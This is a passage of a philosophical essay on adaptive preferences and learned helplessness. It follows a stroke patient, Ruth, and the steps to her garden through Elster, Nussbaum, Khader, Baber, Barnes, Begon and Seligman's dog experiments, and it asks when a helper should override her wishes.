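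Ruth can flourish without gardening, so a preference for the radio does not by itself meet the first condition. It might if staying in meant that she never went outdoors, saw no neighbours and lost the remaining strength in her leg. The retired footballer's preference for bowls does not meet the condition either, which explains why nobody thinks he needs help. On Elster's account, his preference would count as adaptive unless he had chosen his new interest deliberately.

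The second condition is easy to meet. Ruth spent 100 days recovering from a stroke in a house that she couldn't leave by the back door. But every other preference she has formed since the stroke, including her liking for the bird feeder and her new neighbour, also developed in those circumstances, so the second condition can't identify a troubling preference on its own.

For the third, someone has to judge what Ruth would have come to prefer if she had recovered in a house with a ramp. If she used to garden every day, it seems unlikely that she would have lost interest. If she never cared for gardens, she would have preferred the radio anyway, and her preference isn't adaptive. Elster's test, whether she is free to do otherwise, can't distinguish these two cases, because she couldn't manage the steps in either. Khader's definition can, but only for an observer who already has a good idea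 of what she would have preferred. The words "we do not think" also leave open whose judgement counts if, for example, Ruth's daughter and her physiotherapist disagree.

Khader's definition doesn't require a preference to have changed. It could therefore include the woman who has used a wheelchair since birth and never wanted to go outside, if staying in was bad for her and she would have wanted to go out had she lived in a better house.

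### Opening the option and leaving the choice

Critics object to judging people's wants by a list. They ask what entitles feminists to march into a village and tell women what to want, and some call the whole approach totalitarian. Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should aim for capability rather than functioning, her word for what a person actually does or is. They should make sure that women can read, vote and leave the house, and let the women decide which of these things to do.

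Nussbaum compares protecting opportunities with protecting religious freedom. A state can require everyone to respect other people's freedom of conscience without imposing a religion on anyone. Similarly, it can protect a set of opportunities without consulting every existing preference, and then let people use them as they please, even if their desires are mistaken. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil and wanted to wear it. When a political lobby asked her to help make the veil compulsory, she vehemently opposed the idea because she wanted other women to have the choice.

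For Ruth, this suggests laying the ramp and letting her decide each morning whether to use it, without anyone wheeling her outside or remarking on how long it had been. This goes further than Nussbaum does, because she is writing about basic political principles and allows that preferences may deserve more weight in other decisions. Her argument gives good support to a public duty to offer ramps to people like Ruth, but weaker support to a machine putting one in Ruth's hallway after she has asked it not to, since what goes in the hallway is also Ruth's choice.

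In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she says that the emphasis on capability avoids the problem of paternalism only "to some extent". The list still favours choices made by critically examining one's habits, and she admits that many people don't live like that.

### When the choice is itself adapted

The reply to the charge of paternalism depends on respecting people who have an option and don't take it. Robeyns points out that this can go wrong when a person has a capability but believes that she doesn't, or that it isn't for people like her. She then leaves it unused and ends up with a worse life than she could have had. Someone who assumes that her preferences are not adaptive will take this for a free choice and, under a theory that aims at capability, should respect it.

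Suppose the assistant lays the ramp on day 101 and shows it to Ruth, so she now has the capability to go out. By day 200, she hasn't used it. She may prefer the radio, or she may think that ramps are for people who are properly disabled and that the neighbours would stare. Someone checking only that she has a way out would be satisfied in both cases. He would avoid paternalism, but he might be abandoning her to a belief she acquired during the first 100 days.

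The same problem can affect the choice of which capabilities to provide. If a council asked people recovering from strokes what it should pay for, those who had given up on going outside might not mention ramps. Robeyns warns that any participatory way of choosing capabilities can have this problem when a group has learned to expect little. Nussbaum's fixed list gives some protection, but it also gives the group less say.

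Robeyns reports that Tania Burchardt (2009) looked for adaptive preferences in the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain that year. Among those who could name goals for themselves, the goals varied with their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to continue in full-time education, past deprivation and experiences of inequality strongly influenced whether they chose to stay on. Burchardt argues that such a systematic link between disadvantage and choice is an injustice, and Robeyns agrees.

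Her finding fits Robeyns's worry well, but it is a pattern across a group. Some of the young people who left may have needed the money, and an analyst who counted them as free to stay may have overestimated what they could do. Others may simply have disliked school. Robeyns accepts that such data can reveal adaptation but do not always let analysts correct for it. In Ruth's case, a large study might show that stroke patients with steps lose interest in their gardens more often than those without. It still would not show whether the steps had affected her interest in this way.

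David Clark (2009) is more sceptical. In development studies, where the argument from adaptation has been most popular, he finds that the available evidence gives it "only limited support" and is not always easy to interpret. This is compatible with Burchardt's finding that background influences choices in one British generation. But neither finding establishes what share of deprived people have adapted, so an observer has no reliable figure to start from when judging whether a contented person in bad circumstances has done so. Robeyns concludes that one should neither ignore adaptation nor see it where it doesn't exist, which is sound advice but hard to apply to a single case such as the woman and the steps.

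In Khader's approach, as Robeyns describes it, a practitioner who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive first tries to understand, with the group, how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If there is still good reason for suspicion, they discuss it openly and look for a way to change things together. Khader calls this approach deliberative perfectionist. It is perfectionist because it uses an idea of a good life that doesn't depend entirely on what people currently want, and deliberative because the practitioner may not simply apply that idea to them. The development researcher Solava Ibrahim proposes a similar process, in which a person reflects critically on her life, develops hopes for better conditions and then makes a plan.

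In such a conversation, a visiting therapist might ask Ruth how she spends the day, whom she sees and what she has stopped doing since the stroke, probably before mentioning the garden. Ruth might say that her neighbour used to talk to her over the fence. They could then discuss whether she misses him, whether he could come round to the front, and whether the steps were part of why she gave up the garden. She might try the ramp once, on a dry afternoon, with the therapist beside her. Or she might explain that for years she had wanted an excuse to stop weeding.

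The therapist would learn far more from this than from 100 days of non-use, and Ruth would have a chance to change the therapist's mind. But the therapist also decides whether there is still reason for suspicion. If Ruth has talked it over, tried the ramp and gone back to the radio, another round of questions would be hard to distinguish from pressure.

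## The case for taking adapted wants at face value

There is a good case for leaving Ruth alone if she has tried the ramp and gone back to the radio, and perhaps even if she has never tried it. Several philosophers think Elster, Sen and Nussbaum make too much of adaptation, but they disagree about what the mistake is. Some defend the adapted want itself, while others doubt that the want ever changed and would lay the ramp.

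### Giving up sensibly

Begon (2015) points out in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that all our preferences are adaptive in the loose sense that they reflect the options we expect to have and a reasonable view of our own abilities. So a critic of Ruth's want has to find something wrong with it besides her having adjusted it to her situation.

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many wants other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. His test is the person's own appraisal of the want. If Ruth can't get out, longing for the garden only makes her miserable, while an interest in radio plays gives her something to look forward to. That interest would count as her own if she stood by it on reflection, but not if she felt ashamed of having given up so easily.

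Ruth's appraisal may have adapted too, since she is judging her life indoors by standards she acquired indoors. A defender of Bruckner can reply that circumstances shape everyone's standards, including the visiting therapist's, and that few appraisals would count if a suspicious origin were enough to disqualify them. This is a fair reply, but some appraisals can still be better than others. If Ruth has never heard of portable ramps, her verdict on staying in depends on a false belief about the alternatives. Someone who wants to defer to her should at least tell her about the ramps first.

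Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, is even more favorable to adaptation that happens without the person noticing. Elster thinks it is better to plan one's wants deliberately, but Baber replies that rationality and autonomy are valuable only as means to getting what one prefers. A little self-deception may spare a person the same frustration with less effort than deliberate planning. She calls this an empirical question and offers no measurements, so it remains a conjecture. But her argument does show that Elster's ranking depends on valuing autonomy for its own sake.

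None of this means Ruth has to adjust. Some people keep wanting what they can't have because giving it up would betray who they are, and Ruth, after forty years of gardening, might be one of them.

### Is the want the problem?

Some philosophers argue that if typical adaptive preferences are a problem, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Suppose Ruth has a neighbour who has always preferred the radio to gardens. Both women now spend every day indoors, and both are content. If this life is bad for people, it is bad for the neighbour too, even though she never adapted, and a theory that measures welfare by satisfied wants is wrong about both women. If it isn't bad for the neighbour, anyone who thinks it is bad for Ruth has to explain why the same contented life is bad for only one of them.

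Elster could answer that the steps produced Ruth's contentment but not her neighbour's, so Ruth's contentment can't justify leaving the steps as they are. But the comparison is hard to reject as a point about welfare. Anyone who thinks Ruth is badly off should be able to say what is missing from her life without mentioning how she came to accept it.

Baber keeps the idea that people do better when they get what they prefer, and blames their circumstances when they do badly. She distinguishes preference from desire, which Nussbaum and others treat as a felt craving. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due thought and with the relevant facts, so people can prefer things they don't crave. Baber, a dieter, no longer yearns for bread and smelly cheese and walks past the bakery section out of habit. She would still choose them if they didn't make her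 fat, so a convincing low-calorie Stilton would leave her better off than losing the craving has. If welfare consisted only of satisfying felt desires, getting rid of a desire would be as good as satisfying it.

She reads Nussbaum's cases the same way. In her view, both women chose the least bad option they believed they had, and neither had come to like bad treatment. Jayamma, the brick worker, would most like a better job. Since none is on offer, she would rather do her present job without resentment than with it, so she doesn't waste energy on being angry. Vasanti stayed with a violent husband because she thought the alternative was living on the street. Her family did take her back, but this was against custom and she'd had good reason not to expect it.

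Baber uses "preference" to mean something close to Ruth's counterfactual want. On her account, Ruth is being sensible, but Ruth's silence about the garden doesn't show that she wants to stay indoors. Baber would presumably provide the ramp but not the counselling, because she says that poor women need money and public services, and she finds it insulting to send them to discussion groups as if the fault were in their heads.

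Baber's evidence that preferences rarely change is that people take better options when they get the chance. The women in Andhra Pradesh demanded clean water once they learned they might get it, so in her view they had preferred it all along. She contrasts them with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber accepts that the hostages' preferences had changed, but she thinks such cases are rare.

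This contrast is weaker evidence than Baber needs. If Ruth goes out on day 101, she may have preferred the garden throughout, or she may have lost interest and regained it. Baber's definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts anyone who would choose the garden when informed as already preferring it. Ruth's refusal wouldn't be strong evidence against Baber's view either, since Baber allows that people may hold back at first because they reasonably doubt that anything will improve. Baber complains that Nussbaum never asked Jayamma what she thought her rights were, but Baber hadn't asked her either.

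### Barnes on disabled people's testimony

The argument closest to Ruth's situation comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects that Nussbaum's approach would discredit disabled people who say that their lives are good. Drawing on Begon's account of it, one can set out the argument in six steps:

1. For Nussbaum, a preference that someone forms in response to reduced options is adaptive if it is for something that she should not, other things being equal, prefer.
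2. The capability approach treats a physical disability as the lack of one or more basic goods, such as health or bodily integrity.
3. On that approach, a disabled life therefore cannot be as good as a similar life without the disability.
4. Many disabled people nevertheless value their lives as they are.
5. Nussbaum must therefore call their preference adaptive and ignore it when she decides which capabilities matter.
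6. Nothing justifies ignoring it, so her account of adaptive preferences is wrong.

Barnes supports the last step by comparing disability with sex and sexuality. Being gay can make a man's life harder, but that is no reason to treat his contentment with it as a coping mechanism. She distinguishes facts about who a person is from outside influences such as kidnapping, where we may distrust a victim who says she is happy with her captor. Barnes thinks that a disability is a fact about who a person is, and that we should trust people who value living with one. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she argues that disability is in no way sub-optimal, though she allows that it may be a harm in a restricted sense.

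Begon attacks the second step. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use one's senses, but that needn't mean all five. Barnes herself quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, on how the world of touch gave her a sense of power and beauty. Begon also thinks Barnes is uncharitable to Nussbaum, who insists that disabled people can and should have every capability on the list. Begon argues that with deafness, blindness and many mobility impairments, people lose central capabilities mainly because of how others have arranged things. Someone who can't walk may lack mobility until she has a wheelchair, and after that she is limited by buildings she can't get into. Only some conditions, such as chronic pain or severe paralysis, take away a central capability whatever anyone else does.

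If Begon is right, the argument fails for most of the people Barnes has in mind, because Nussbaum has no reason to ignore them. But Barnes has identified a real danger. An observer who already believes that a disability ruins a life will treat every disabled person's report of being happy as a sign of adaptation.

Barnes's argument applies to only part of what Ruth might say. If Ruth says that she is all right as she is, weak leg included, the argument gives the assistant good reason to believe her. It doesn't settle whether she wants to go into the garden, since the three steps are not a fact about Ruth. She could be content with her leg and furious about the steps. Taking disabled people at their word often means changing something. Begon quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that deaf people don't ask to be compensated for being unable to hear, but insist that sign language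 is as valuable as speech.

There is also more reason to trust Ruth when she says that she likes her life than when she says that she wouldn't like it any better with a ramp. She has special knowledge of the life she leads, but the second claim compares it with one she hasn't yet led, in which she has both a weak leg and a ramp. Still, she is better placed to make that comparison than a visitor who has never had a stroke, because she has lived in the house both before and after hers.

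### Khader's three errors

Khader believes that adaptive preferences exist, but she warns that people who go looking for them tend to make three mistakes.

One mistake is to treat a limit in someone's surroundings as a fact about her psychology. A physiotherapist makes it by writing "poorly motivated" in Ruth's notes when she needs a rail, and might then offer her confidence training. Survey answers can mislead in a similar way. Baber discusses surveys asking whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife, to which 96 per cent of women in Rwanda said yes. She suspects that many women in such surveys were reporting the local rules rather than their own views, since people who know of no other rules may not separate the two. In Nigeria the share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44 to 21 per cent between 2003 and 2013. Baber thinks that women who learn how people live elsewhere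 start to distinguish the local rules from their own views. The fall could also mean that their values changed, and we can't tell which from the figures. The same ambiguity could easily arise with Ruth. When she says "I'm not to go down those steps", she may be repeating what the hospital told her, which doesn't tell us whether she would like to go down them.

When someone gives up one thing for another, an observer may also wrongly conclude that she doesn't want what she gave up. Baber turns down summer teaching because she values her free time, but she doesn't prefer less money to more. Begon, following Khader, makes a similar point about the widows near Calcutta. A woman might go hungry so that her children can eat, because she cares more about them than about herself or because she will need them to look after her later. Ruth may be staying in to spare her daughter the worry, or to save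 her strength for a Sunday visit to her sister, and she may still value the garden as much as ever.

People also fail to recognise a good life when it is unlike their own. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of sex and forgoes it, with asexual people who regard it as unimportant and think their lives are going well without it. Someone who assumes everybody wants what the monk gave up will misunderstand the asexual people. Ruth's days might be full of serials, telephone calls and a long-running argument with a cousin about the family tree, but they may look empty to a visitor who loves gardening.

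All three mistakes lead people to see adaptation where there is none. An observer who avoids them will suspect adaptation in fewer people, but may still meet someone whose interest has faded because of the steps.

### Being glad afterwards

Ruth's later approval can't settle such a case without some reason to trust her judgment under one arrangement more than under the other. Suppose the assistant lays the ramp despite her mild protest, and by day 130 she goes out every morning and says she is glad of it. This could mean that the assistant was right, but she may have adapted to the ramp just as she had adapted to the steps. If the ramp had stayed in the cupboard, she might be saying on day 130 that she was glad nobody had bothered her.

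Ehnmark's case shows how badly the test can go wrong. According to Baber, Ehnmark met one of her captors several times after his arrest, and their families became friends. Her lasting affection may be a good reason not to interfere with the friendship, but it doesn't justify the kidnapping. Similarly, many people who become disabled later value their lives, but it would be monstrous to disable someone for that reason. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that Barnes fails to explain their conviction that causing disability is wrong. Barnes's *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* answers that they misconstrue her view. Whoever is right, one can say that the decision was never the other person's to make, even if the person affected is later glad of it.

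Dismissing Ruth's pleasure in the garden as "only adaptation" would be too quick, though. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that the term covers a range of processes whose differences matter for ethics. Getting used to cold air on her face, for example, is different from telling herself that the garden is lovely because the assistant went to so much trouble. It therefore helps to ask what produced her pleasure.

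The best reason for trusting the later Ruth is that she has more options. With the ramp down, she passes Elster's test of being free to do otherwise. Begon similarly thinks that a person's rejection of a central capability is reliable evidence about its importance only if that person has had the chance to exercise it. She doesn't require the person to value the capability, which avoids a circle she sees in Nussbaum's account. In that account, only people with reliable preferences help draw up the list of central capabilities, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it.

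The main attraction of this reason is that it doesn't assume gardens are good for people. But it applies only if Ruth really can stay in, not if the assistant wheels her out every morning until she comes to like it. Begon's proposal also leaves some doubt about whether to distrust Ruth's earlier indifference. Begon distrusts preferences that people form without a central capability, but says she excludes only people who have never experienced the opportunity they reject. If getting outdoors is such a capability and Ruth gardened for years before her stroke, she came to reject the garden when she couldn't get to it, but she has plenty of experience of what she is rejecting.

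The present Ruth's preference also carries some weight, because someone has to decide today and she is the only Ruth who can be asked. Once she has come to love the garden, going out may well be best for her. It doesn't follow that going through the change was best for her beforehand, when she was content and would have had to put up with the upheaval. Nussbaum could side with the later Ruth by saying that a life with a way outdoors is simply better, but that argument would rest on her theory of value and wouldn't need Ruth's gladness.

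### Contentment and entitlement

Begon distinguishes two kinds of adaptive preference. A well-being adaptive preference is a poor guide to the person's own interests, and she would be better off if she dropped it and got what she then wanted. A justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what a fair distribution would give people, though it may be perfectly rational and serve the person well in her circumstances. A preference can be one, both or neither. The distinction separates two claims that people often conflate, that a contented person is not badly off and that nobody owes her anything.

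| Whose preference | A poor guide to her or his interests? | A poor guide to what others owe? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostage who doesn't want to be freed | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who says the grapes are sour | Yes | No, since nobody owes him grapes |
| A widow who accepts hunger so that her children can eat | No, given her circumstances | Yes |
| Someone who wants enough to eat | No | No |

A welfarist who derives people's entitlements directly from their interests must accept both claims or reject both. Anyone else can say that the widow is no fool and should still have more food. Even Baber, who defends a utilitarian view, needs a further principle of fairness, such as judging a society by its worst-off member, to say who should get what.

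Ruth's place in the table depends partly on whether she has another way to get outdoors. If she doesn't, she may be like the widow, in that she is sensible to enjoy the radio and still entitled to a ramp. If she does, she is at worst more like the fox.

Begon's distinction has some uncomfortable results. If society removed every barrier that deaf people face, she thinks justice would not entitle them to a cure for deafness, even if some of them badly wanted one. And if people with severe paralysis said that mobility was inessential to a good life, she would still keep mobility on the list, although no social reform could give them the experience she asks for. She expects few people to hold such a view, but knows of no research on whether people who adapt to a disability come to reject the capabilities they lack. In a later chapter, *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020), she says that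 only the well-being kind of adaptive preferences are irrational but that all adaptive preferences are nonautonomous, which will only partly reassure anyone who shares Elster's concern for autonomy.

Begon mainly asks whose preferences should help decide what everyone is entitled to. She doesn't propose making people use what they get, and notes that most capability theorists think doing so would backfire or violate people's autonomy.

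## Learned helplessness: giving up without ceasing to want

If learned helplessness keeps Ruth indoors, she would love an hour among her beans and could get down the steps this afternoon, but she stays in her chair because trying has never worked.

The idea of learned helplessness came from an accidental finding in an animal laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that two graduate students had given dogs a series of tones and electric shocks for a different purpose. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape shock by jumping a small hurdle, which other dogs learned very easily.

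### Three groups of dogs

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested whether dogs failed to escape because of the earlier shocks themselves or because they had been unable to stop them. They divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the escape group hung in a cloth hammock and received 64 shocks, about a minute and a half apart, which they could end by pressing a panel on either side of the head. Dogs in the "yoked" group hung in the same hammock, but their panels did nothing. To match the shocks across the two groups, each yoked shock lasted as long as the escape group's average on the same trial, for a total of 226 seconds. The remaining eight dogs received no shocks at this stage.

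A day later, every dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a current came through the floor. A dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier. If it had not jumped within a minute of the lights dimming, the trial ended.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
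|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop the earlier shocks | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Could not stop them (yoked) | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| Had no earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked. When the six yoked dogs that had done worst were tested again in the box a week later, five failed on every trial. Seligman and Maier had dropped two dogs from the escape group for never learning to use the panel, which could have made that group's results look better. They tested one later and it escaped normally, but the other was too ill to test.

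Two findings count against the idea that the yoked dogs had got used to shock and no longer minded it enough to jump, as if Ruth no longer cared enough about the garden. The escape group had just as much shock to get used to. Overmier and Seligman also raised the current in the shuttle box almost to the point where a dog's muscles lock, and their dogs still failed. Dogs that experimenters had paralysed with curare during the first shocks failed in the shuttle box too, which counts against another explanation, that the dogs had learned to hold themselves in some way that made the shocks hurt less.

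Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, describe about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock. When later shocked in a box they could escape, two thirds were helpless and the rest escaped normally. A helpless dog ran about frantically at the first shock, then lay down and whined. Yet when someone opened a door on the far side of the box at the end of the session, the same dog would often jump across and leave. It was evidently able to jump, and it had not come to like being in the box.

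In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier gave some dogs ten escapable trials in the shuttle box before the inescapable shocks in the hammock. These dogs later escaped as well as dogs that had never had the inescapable shocks. Nine other dogs first received shocks in the shuttle box that ended regardless of what they did. Familiarity with the box did not protect them. The protected dogs also pressed the useless panels in the hammock more often than dogs new to shock. If people are similar, a woman who has always fixed things for herself might keep trying the steps long after her neighbour would have given up.

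### What it means to control an outcome

The experiments depend on a definition of controllability, the degree to which an outcome depends on what one does. It compares two probabilities: the probability that the outcome happens if one performs an act, and the probability that it happens if one doesn't. In symbols, an act A gives control over an outcome O when

P(O | A) ≠ P(O | not A)

An outcome is uncontrollable when, for every act available to an animal, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the animal performs that act. Learning theorists of the time had mostly studied only how likely an outcome is after an act. But a dog whose shock stops after it presses a panel has learned little unless it also knows how often shocks stop when it doesn't press. Control can also be partial, as in one of Maier and Seligman's examples, where a reward follows half the time when an animal responds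 and a fifth of the time when it doesn't.

Just after her stroke, Ruth never reaches the garden, whether or not she tries the steps. Her probability of getting there is zero either way, so she has no control. If her son carries her down every Sunday whatever she does or says, the probability on Sundays is one either way, and she still has no control, even though she gets to the garden. With a ramp, she gets there if she tries and not otherwise, so she has control.

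These are the actual probabilities, and Ruth may be wrong about them. In the original theory, helplessness came from expecting that nothing one does will make a difference, whether or not this is true. Maier and Seligman thought that after experiencing having no control, an animal tries less, often becomes distressed, and has trouble learning that an act worked. Some yoked dogs jumped the barrier once, escaped the shock, and then went back to sitting through it. So if Ruth got down the steps one morning, she might think it was luck.

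### Students, noise and puzzles

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, repeated the experiment with 96 students and a loud tone. He told those in the first stage that they could do something to stop the tone, but this was true for only half of them. A third group skipped that stage. Then everyone tried a box with a sliding knob that could stop the tone. Students who had faced the unstoppable tone failed on more than half of the 18 trials. Those who had been able to stop the tone earlier failed on 13 per cent, and those who had skipped the first stage failed on 11 per cent.

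Hiroto also told some students that the knob task depended on skill, and others that it was a guessing game. The second group responded more slowly, though they didn't fail to stop the tone more often. Being told that you have no control over an outcome can therefore have part of the effect of learning it from experience. A ward sister who tells Ruth that steps are "a matter of luck now" may do some harm.

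Hiroto had not matched the amount of noise the groups heard. Students who could not stop the tone heard it for five seconds a trial, while those who could heard it for an average of 1.4 seconds. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) corrected this in four small experiments that combined noise and puzzles. Unsolvable puzzles made students worse at stopping a noise, and inescapable noise generally made them worse at solving anagrams. Unsolvable puzzles had no clear effect on solving anagrams at first, but they did when the researchers repeated that experiment with four puzzles instead of three. The repeat is weaker evidence than the other experiments because they changed the procedure after seeing the first result.

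Students who couldn't stop the noise rated it about as unpleasant as those who could, so they presumably still wanted it to end. Students given impossible tasks reported more frustration but said they tried as hard as everyone else. Ruth might likewise say, sincerely, that she has done her best with the steps. Hiroto and Seligman admit that the students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, so nobody knows whether any helplessness lasted outside it.

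### How people explain failing

People who find that nothing works usually ask why. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1985), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, revised the theory to include how people answer that question. In their view, a person notices that her actions make no difference, finds an explanation, and uses it to form an expectation about the future. That expectation makes her give up.

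"Learned Helplessness in Humans: Critique and Reformulation" (1978) describes a father who tries everything to save a child with leukaemia and concludes that nobody could have done it. The paper calls this universal helplessness. It also describes a student who studies endlessly, hires tutors, still fails, and decides he is stupid. His helplessness is personal, because he thinks other people could pass. Both stop trying, but only the student thinks less of himself.

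Ruth could believe either that no one with a bad leg could manage those steps or that any other stroke patient would be out there by now. Abramson and colleagues quote the psychologist Albert Bandura on how the help a person needs depends on this kind of difference. Someone who doubts her own ability needs to build skill and confidence, whereas someone who is sure of her ability but expects no result needs her surroundings to change. For Ruth, this is roughly the choice between practising on the steps and having a ramp.

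Explanations also differ in how long people expect the cause to last and how much they expect it to affect. Someone who thinks "My leg is still weak" may try again next month, but someone who thinks "I'm too old for this" expects no improvement. Someone who thinks "I can't do anything any more" might also stop using the telephone.

### Why Ruth stops after nine attempts

A simple calculation shows how someone can give up for good without wanting the thing any less. Suppose Ruth values a morning in the garden at 10 and each attempt at the steps costs her 1 in effort. She doesn't know her chance of success and begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After each attempt, her estimate is

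(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

She tries whenever 10 times this estimate is at least 1.

| Failures so far | Her estimated chance of success | Expected gain from another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 6 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 in 11 | −0.09 |

In her first weeks at home she fails nine times in a row. By her estimate, the ninth attempt was barely worth making and a tenth isn't, so she stops. By day 60 her leg has recovered enough for her to succeed nine times in ten, which would make an attempt worth 8. But her estimate changes only when she tries, so on day 100 she still puts her chance of success at 1 in 11. A morning in the garden is still worth 10 to her. If she had instead lost interest in the garden without noticing, as Elster describes, that value would have fallen, but her mornings would look the same to anyone watching.

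Ruth has reasoned sensibly from what she has seen, though she is short-sighted in this model. One success after nine failures would raise her estimate to 1 in 6 and make later attempts worthwhile again. If she considered just two further mornings, this possibility would justify a tenth attempt. She would still stop eventually if she kept failing and gave less weight to more distant mornings.

She also treats her chance of success as fixed, which is a poor assumption for someone recovering from a stroke. If she gave old failures less weight as time passed, her estimate would drift back up and she would try again. So it matters how she explains the failures. She has a reason to discount what happened in the first fortnight if she blames a leg that is getting better, but not if she blames her age.

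### Leading the dogs across

In this calculation, a single success would be enough to get Ruth to try again, but dogs needed much more. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) worked with four dogs that had been in the first 1967 experiment and had failed to escape on every trial in two sessions a week apart. They first took away the barrier, leaving only a low divider, then opened a window on the safe side and called "Here, boy". One dog began to cross reliably after 20 trials, but the other three stayed where they were.

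The experimenters then tied two long leashes to each of these three dogs and pulled the dog across to safety on every trial. The dogs began to cross by themselves after 20, 35 and 50 pulls, and the experimenters could pull more gently over time. They gradually raised the barrier to its old height. All four dogs then escaped or avoided the shock on every trial, including some held at least five days later.

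Seligman and colleagues took the large number of pulls as evidence that the dogs had trouble connecting the crossing with the relief. The dogs may also have needed so many because someone else was moving them, which left them little control. If Ruth's therapist holds her tightly all the way down the steps, Ruth may conclude that she managed them only because of the therapist. She would get better evidence of her own ability if the therapist held her elbow lightly and then let go. Four dogs are too few to show how many attempts anyone needs, and the study had no untreated comparison group.

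Nothing here justifies taking Ruth down against her will. The experimenters knew the dogs would be better off on the other side because there was no shock there, but Ruth's helper is still trying to find out whether she would be better off in the garden.

### The original explanation reversed

For decades the explanation was that animals become passive because they learn that they have no control. Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, reversed this. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events, and that animals can learn that they have control, which prevents the passivity. The 1967 results fit both accounts, because the escape and yoked groups would differ in the same way whether the escape group had learned that it had control or the yoked group had learned that it had none.

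The evidence for the reversal comes mainly from experiments on rats. Baratta and colleagues describe a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, the dorsal raphe nucleus, which releases serotonin into areas that govern fear and escape. The brain regions that excite this cluster respond equally to shocks that the rat can and can't stop. But when the rat can stop them, part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and damps down the cluster's activity. Without that damping, the cluster remains oversensitive for a few days, and the rat is fearful and poor at escaping.

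Two experiments tested the role of the prefrontal cortex. In one, researchers silenced the region in rats that could stop a shock by turning a wheel. The rats learned to turn the wheel just as well, but afterwards behaved as if they had had no control. In the other, researchers activated the region during inescapable shocks, and the rats later escaped well when escape was possible. Protection depended on the brain responding as it does to control, whether or not the rat had control.

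An early experience of control can also protect male rats for a long time. Males that had been able to stop shocks at 35 days old coped normally with inescapable shocks 56 days later. Females learned just as well as males to turn the wheel that stopped the shocks, but gained no protection from it. They seemed to learn it as a habit, using a different brain circuit. When researchers blocked one kind of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females used the same circuit as the males and were protected too. Baratta and colleagues say nobody knows whether people show a similar sex difference.

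There is less evidence from human brains. Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, gave pairs of volunteers the same mild shocks and loud buzzer, but only one person in each pair could stop them. Those with control showed weaker responses in several brain areas involved in anxiety. Earlier human studies had given mixed results, and this one measured reactions to the shock itself, not whether anyone later gave up. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, review this research and propose, as a hypothesis rather than a trial result, that people could be taught to expect control, which might help treat depression.

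The reversal changes what Ruth would need. On the old account, she has learned something false about the steps and has to unlearn it. On the new one, weeks of pain and fright could have made her passive without teaching her anything, and she needs to experience control over what happens to her. On either account, it should help her to make an attempt that succeeds through her own effort. On the new one, success at something else might also help, since control over one kind of stress protected male rats against another.

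### From the shuttle box to the back door

The animals' helplessness often wore off quickly. Overmier and Seligman found none in dogs first tested 48 hours after inescapable shock. Helplessness lasted longer in dogs that had already failed in the shuttle box. Seligman and Groves (1970), in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, found that repetition also prolonged it. Dogs still failed a week after several spaced sessions of inescapable shock, but not after a single session. According to *Encore*, a review of animal models, the effect lasts up to a week in rats and two or three days in mice.

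Ruth has stayed in for 100 days, so an oversensitive cluster of brain cells that recovers within days can't explain her case unless something keeps setting it off. Her unchanging estimate of 1 in 11 could explain it, because beliefs don't wear off in the same way. But that explanation comes from the calculation rather than from experiments. If anything, the dogs that recovered after 48 hours are evidence that a learned expectation that trying is useless can fade without any new attempts.

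A shuttle box is also much simpler than a house. The dog gets the same shock repeatedly and can end it with one safe jump, while Ruth could break a hip. Suppose that by day 60 every failure means a fall, and that a fall counts as −100 for her. Even with a 9 in 10 chance of success, an attempt is then worth 9 − 1 − 10, or −2, and she is right to stay in. An observer who knew only that she could usually manage the steps might call her helpless when she was being careful. If someone were beside her to catch her, most of that risk would disappear, and the observer could learn more from her refusal.

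Researchers also cannot easily tell what a helpless animal expects. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026) treats the learned helplessness procedure as an analogue of features such as hopelessness, not as direct evidence of an animal's thoughts.

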